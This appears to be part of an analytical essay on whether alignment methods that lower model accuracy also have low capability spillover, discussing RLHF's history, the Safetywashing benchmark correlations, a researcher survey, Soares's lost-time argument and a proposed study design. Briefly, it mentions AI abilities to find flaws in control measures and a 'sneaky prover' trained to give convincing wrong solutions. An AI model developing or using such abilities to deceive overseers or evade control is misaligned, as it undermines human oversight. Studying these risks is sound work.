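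Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, still holds that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He does not conclude that people should stop such work. He is torn, because working on real systems is also the easiest way to make progress on safety. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* similarly describes a "capabilities capture", in which RLHF's effects on capabilities became more prominent than its effects on safety.

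Part of this disagreement is about what to count as spillover. Christiano says that RLHF does not seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, and that it speeds up AI indirectly by making it more useful. The results from Anthropic's large models support his first claim. But more useful AI attracts investment, which pays for larger and generally more capable models, so a technique can contribute a lot to capabilities without itself raising any benchmark score. The comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, between a safety measure and general capability, would not have detected this kind of spillover.

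RLHF therefore counts against the strong form of the inference from a measured tax to low spillover. Even Christiano, who gives one of the lowest estimates of the work's effect, thinks people should not dismiss it. OpenAI had mostly removed the tax by the time it released the model, so the relevant tax was arguably close to zero. But the first measurement does not show how much of a tax later work will remove, and OpenAI's customers preferred the model despite its remaining losses on reading and translation.

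### Methods with a tax that have not spread in this way

Two other methods with an alignment tax had no comparable effect. One is the safety restrictions on DALL·E 2, which Leike gives as an example of a tax that may have held back adoption. There is no well-known case of a developer using those restrictions to make a better image generator. However, nobody published a score for this tax, so the restrictions are a weaker example of a measured one.

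The other is a way of filtering training data, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. In 2021, Ngo and others removed documents from a pretraining set if a language model gave a high probability to harmful phrases, written by the researchers, coming next. Models trained on the remaining documents wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. Developers filter training data for many reasons, but this filter has no known use for making models more capable.

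Both methods remove something, either from the model's outputs or from its training data. RLHF instead taught the model to follow instructions, which customers wanted for reasons unrelated to safety. With so few cases, this difference could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to ask what a method teaches a model as well as how much it reduces accuracy. Legibility training and decomposition both teach a model something, so they look more like RLHF in this respect.

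RLHF is also famous because it spread. A method that lowered accuracy and was never adopted by other developers is much harder to remember, so a list of examples from memory will contain too many like RLHF. Suppose researchers published 20 alignment methods with a tax in those years. If only RLHF had large spillover, a tax was still usually a sign of low spillover, but if eight of the methods did, it was a poor guide. The history of RLHF is equally consistent with both. To find out, someone would have to list the alignment methods published in a given period before looking at what became of them, record which had a tax, and trace how other developers used each one.

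## Correlations across models and the judgement of researchers

Tracing what became of a method, as one can for RLHF, takes years. It is quicker and easier to check whether scores on a safety test rise with general ability across existing models, or to ask researchers what they think, but both give weaker evidence.

### How a safety test can track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a team that included Hendrycks, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. Safetywashing is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. A company might train a larger model, for example, and advertise its better score on a safety benchmark. They check a benchmark in four steps:

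1. They collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescale each test so that the average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. This stops tests with widely spread scores from dominating.
3. They use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 tests on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this sum is its capabilities score. The sum accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.
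4. They rank the models by capabilities score and by the safety benchmark, then calculate how closely the rankings agree (Spearman's correlation). If a low number on the safety benchmark means a safer model, they first reverse the scale.

Mixtral 8x22B has a capabilities score of 4.85, Llama-3 70B has 4.58 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B has −7.56. If all 12 tests had equal weight, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score √12, or about 3.5. Mixtral's score would then be equivalent to scoring about 1.4 standard deviations above average on each test.

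The next table gives examples of high, low and negative correlations. The capabilities scores are real, but the safety tests and the models' ranks on them are invented.

| Model | Capabilities score | Rank on test A | Rank on test B | Rank on test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
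| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with capability | | +0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

A developer could improve its score on test A just by training a bigger model. That would probably make little difference on test B and worsen the score on test C.

Two tests of how well models satisfy people resembled test A. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had a correlation of 62.1%. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers can raise these alignment scores without making anything safer.

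Hendrycks and Mazeika had earlier recommended a similar check for individual methods. Their running example is anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has met before. A good detector can trigger a fail-safe in an unfamiliar situation, and they suggest that one might eventually help to reveal deception. For image models, they in effect recommend plotting detection performance against ImageNet accuracy. If every 2 extra points of accuracy come with 1 extra point of detection across ordinary models, a lab that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 and detection from 75 to 80 has only moved along the trend. A lab that keeps accuracy at 70 and raises detection from 75 to 85 has improved safety specifically.

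### Why a low correlation is weak evidence of low spillover

Ren and colleagues treat a benchmark's correlation with general ability as low if it is below 40%. A low correlation shows that the benchmark measures something else, though they caution that it doesn't show the benchmark is a good one. It also doesn't show that research on the benchmark has low spillover, because the correlation describes existing models and spillover depends on what people do with the research.

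Even if the readability of a model's solutions had no correlation with its general ability, researchers who wanted more readable solutions might train a verifier. A developer could then use that verifier to pick better answers from any model, and the correlation would still be zero.

The correlation can also have the opposite sign to the effect of a method. Larger models might write clearer solutions and solve more problems, so that legibility and ability rise together across models. Yet Kirchner and colleagues found that training one model for legibility lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. A measured tax at least comes from changing one thing about one model, whereas the models in a correlation differ in size, training data and developer. The weak negative correlation that Roytburg and colleagues found between accuracy and helpfulness to weaker readers has the same limitation.

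A low correlation can also come from a noisy test. If the true correlation with capability is 0.7 but only 30% of the variation in safety scores reflects real differences between models, the expected observed correlation is about 0.7 × √0.3 = 0.38, just under the 40% threshold. Small samples add uncertainty. With 26 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The uncertainty here is larger because many of the models come from the same families.

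For RLHF, the correlation would have been a better guide than the tax. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains for, and their high correlation with capability would have been a reason to expect spillover. OpenAI's benchmark losses suggested low spillover. But the correlation would have been right partly by luck. It is high because more capable models give better answers, while RLHF spread because it made models of a given ability more useful.

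Ren and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be uncorrelated with capability. For several research areas, they gave plausible arguments for and against working on them. One argument for working on alignment is that it concerns a system's goals rather than its capabilities. One against is that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences makes it smarter. Neither argument shows how high the correlation is. If such reasoning poorly predicts a number that researchers can calculate, it probably predicts spillover, which nobody has measured, even less well.

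### What alignment researchers said in 2024

The best-known survey of alignment researchers' views on spillover comes from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research of its own. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the survey, which about 125 people answered on a five-point agreement scale. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which AE Studio published later that year, reports that about 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents also predicted how the field as a whole would answer, and they expected much more hostility to capabilities work than the survey found.

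The wording makes the 70% hard to interpret. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so someone who would refuse to fund a project with a 20% chance of doing so could still disagree with the statement. "Mutually exclusive" is also extreme because it rules out any overlap. Neither item covered how large the spillover is, or whether a method that lowers accuracy is safer to publish.

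Berg and colleagues think the respondents believe capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much to it. Respondents might instead expect substantial spillover and think the safety gains are worth it. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), a longer report that also covers effective altruists, more than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They evidently cared about speed, but the survey had no question about how they reconciled the two views.

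The sample is also limited because AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong. It offered to give $40 to charity for each respondent who was a researcher with current grant funding. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The donations listed add up to $3,720, or 93 people, so about a quarter of the 125 may not have qualified or chosen a charity. AE Studio reports that stricter exclusions didn't change the main results. With 125 random respondents, the margin of error on the 70% would be about 8 points, but people who read LessWrong and fill in surveys are not a random sample. People who do alignment research for a living also have a reason to think it should be done.

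### How large the spillover could be

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much safety research as a whole speeds up AI. In a forum discussion after the release of ChatGPT, a commenter who had done early work on human feedback expected that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. The commenter reasoned that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by perhaps 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends so much on computing power. Safety researchers would add less, since speed isn't their aim.

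The estimate assumes that a safety researcher who ignores spillover contributes at most a third as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does (1% divided by 3%). That is easy to believe of someone who works on abstract theory, but less obvious for someone who trains verifiers or works out how to split long tasks between agents, because capabilities researchers do nearly the same work. But if the 3% is right, the total would be small even if safety researchers contributed just as much.

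The commenter called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. Someone else replied that some of the most valuable ideas in AI seem to come from safety researchers, and gave human feedback as the prime example. The commenter answered that most of safety researchers' ideas are irrelevant to progress, and that safety-minded people sped up AI mainly by deliberately training bigger models, above all GPT-3.

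Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) supports parts of both positions. Ngo, who did safety research at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, recalls colleagues presenting WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, as an alignment project because looking things up would make models more honest. Several alignment-motivated researchers joined it, and ChatGPT later inherited much of its code. He also credits Geoffrey Irving's arrival at DeepMind with producing a serious push towards large language models there. These examples make the effect of safety researchers look much larger than 1%, but the commenter would point out that they include deliberate work on making models bigger.

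Ngo's history is weaker evidence about oversight methods. He writes that researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards principled ways for people to verify what AI systems do, but that for the most part the next step never came. So most of the spillover he describes came from the preparatory work. He does expect oversight to matter more from now on, and he thinks methods for grading work that nobody can currently verify might become "the next big capabilities bottleneck". He expects most of these methods to work well enough to produce training data for current models, but not well enough to oversee much stronger ones. If he is right, oversight research could have large spillover whether or not the first experiments show a tax.

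#### Whether developers leave anything for outsiders to add

In 2026, the critic who gave the example of the Ainu language argued that spillover into general abilities is not a very large worry, because AI companies already try so hard to train those abilities. Outsiders would probably add little. Ngo's history gives a reason to distrust this kind of argument. He thinks the people who built early chatbots probably told themselves that someone else would build them anyway, when that someone was likely to be another group of alignment researchers with the same excuse. However, the argument is stronger now than it was then. Ngo himself reports that five technology companies' capital spending exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production.

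The critic worries more about abilities that would help an AI system take over but that companies have no commercial reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Nobody else is working on these, so safety researchers could have a large effect on them. In oversight research, the sneaky prover is a possible example, since few customers would pay for convincing wrong solutions. The sneaky prover's skill may not count as spillover into general abilities, but a tax on the helpful prover gives no information about it.

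#### Soares on lost time

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He argues that some alignment work has to happen in sequence, so adding people later can't make up for lost time. In his simplified example, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away and some research brings it forward by two years, nobody can finish any of the four long pieces, even if that research completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

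In this example, even a 1% speed-up, which is more than the estimate, would shorten 26 years to about 25.7 and still leave time for the long pieces. Only a speed-up of more than 4% would push the date below 25 years. Soares's argument is therefore strongest if safety research speeds up AI by several percent, or if there was hardly any time to spare to begin with. Someone who thinks AGI is only a few years away may conclude that there is already too little time for the long pieces, in which case losing a few weeks matters mainly for other work.

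The commenter who gave the 1% estimate prefers to value research as

safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is how much safety progress a unit of acceleration costs. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration beats a project with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration whenever X is below 9. Soares in effect thinks X is very large, because the time lost is time that researchers can't buy back. He still supports some research that might advance capabilities, particularly theoretical work that needs long, uninterrupted thought, provided the researchers are careful about what they publish. He also thinks mainstream research is less likely to change timelines much, because someone else would probably have the same idea within months or years. Legibility training and decomposition are fairly mainstream ideas, so by his own reasoning their spillover is probably modest.

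These estimates are based on how many people work on what, how far computing power limits progress and who would have made a discovery anyway, and none of them uses a measured tax.

### A direct test

Nobody seems to have traced a complete list of methods with and without an alignment tax, though the history of RLHF gives reason to run that test. Ngo's history comes closest, but he chose cases for their influence and recorded no taxes.

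The researchers running the test would first choose a period, such as 2018 to 2023, and list every published method that fits a definition of oversight written in advance. For each method, they would record the first reported tax, along with the baseline, tasks and model size. They would need to separate methods that were tested and showed no loss from methods that were never tested for one. Different people should record the taxes and trace each method's later history, since someone who knew that nobody had used a method could easily read an ambiguous result as a tax.

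The researchers would then follow every method for the same period, perhaps three years. They would find some of the uses in papers, model documentation and public code, and might find others by interviewing developers. They would need to record direct adoption, follow-up research and by-products separately.

The fact that people used a technique, such as decomposition, also doesn't show that oversight research helped them use it. Judges would have to estimate how much later each use would have come without that research. Citations would help only a little, since papers can omit even obvious predecessors, as DeepSeek's did. A comparison with ordinary machine-learning methods of the same age would show how often any published idea spreads.

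The researchers would compare the share of high-spillover methods that started with a tax with the same share among low-spillover methods. If the true shares were 40% and 70%, as in the earlier invented example, and 30 of 100 methods had high spillover, the expected gap of 30 points would be almost three times its standard error of about 10.5 points. With only 20 methods, the standard error would be about 23 points, and the study could easily miss the difference. There may not be 100 oversight methods with either a reported tax or a clear absence of one, so the researchers might have to include other kinds of alignment method.

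Uses inside the leading companies would be the hardest to trace, because these companies publish less about their training than they used to. OpenAI's reported universal verifier is an example. A method whose use went unrecorded would appear to have low spillover, which would bias the comparison if companies were more likely to keep quiet about methods that worked well. Developers could reduce the problem by answering a confidential questionnaire about a fixed list of methods, without having to reveal how they used each one.
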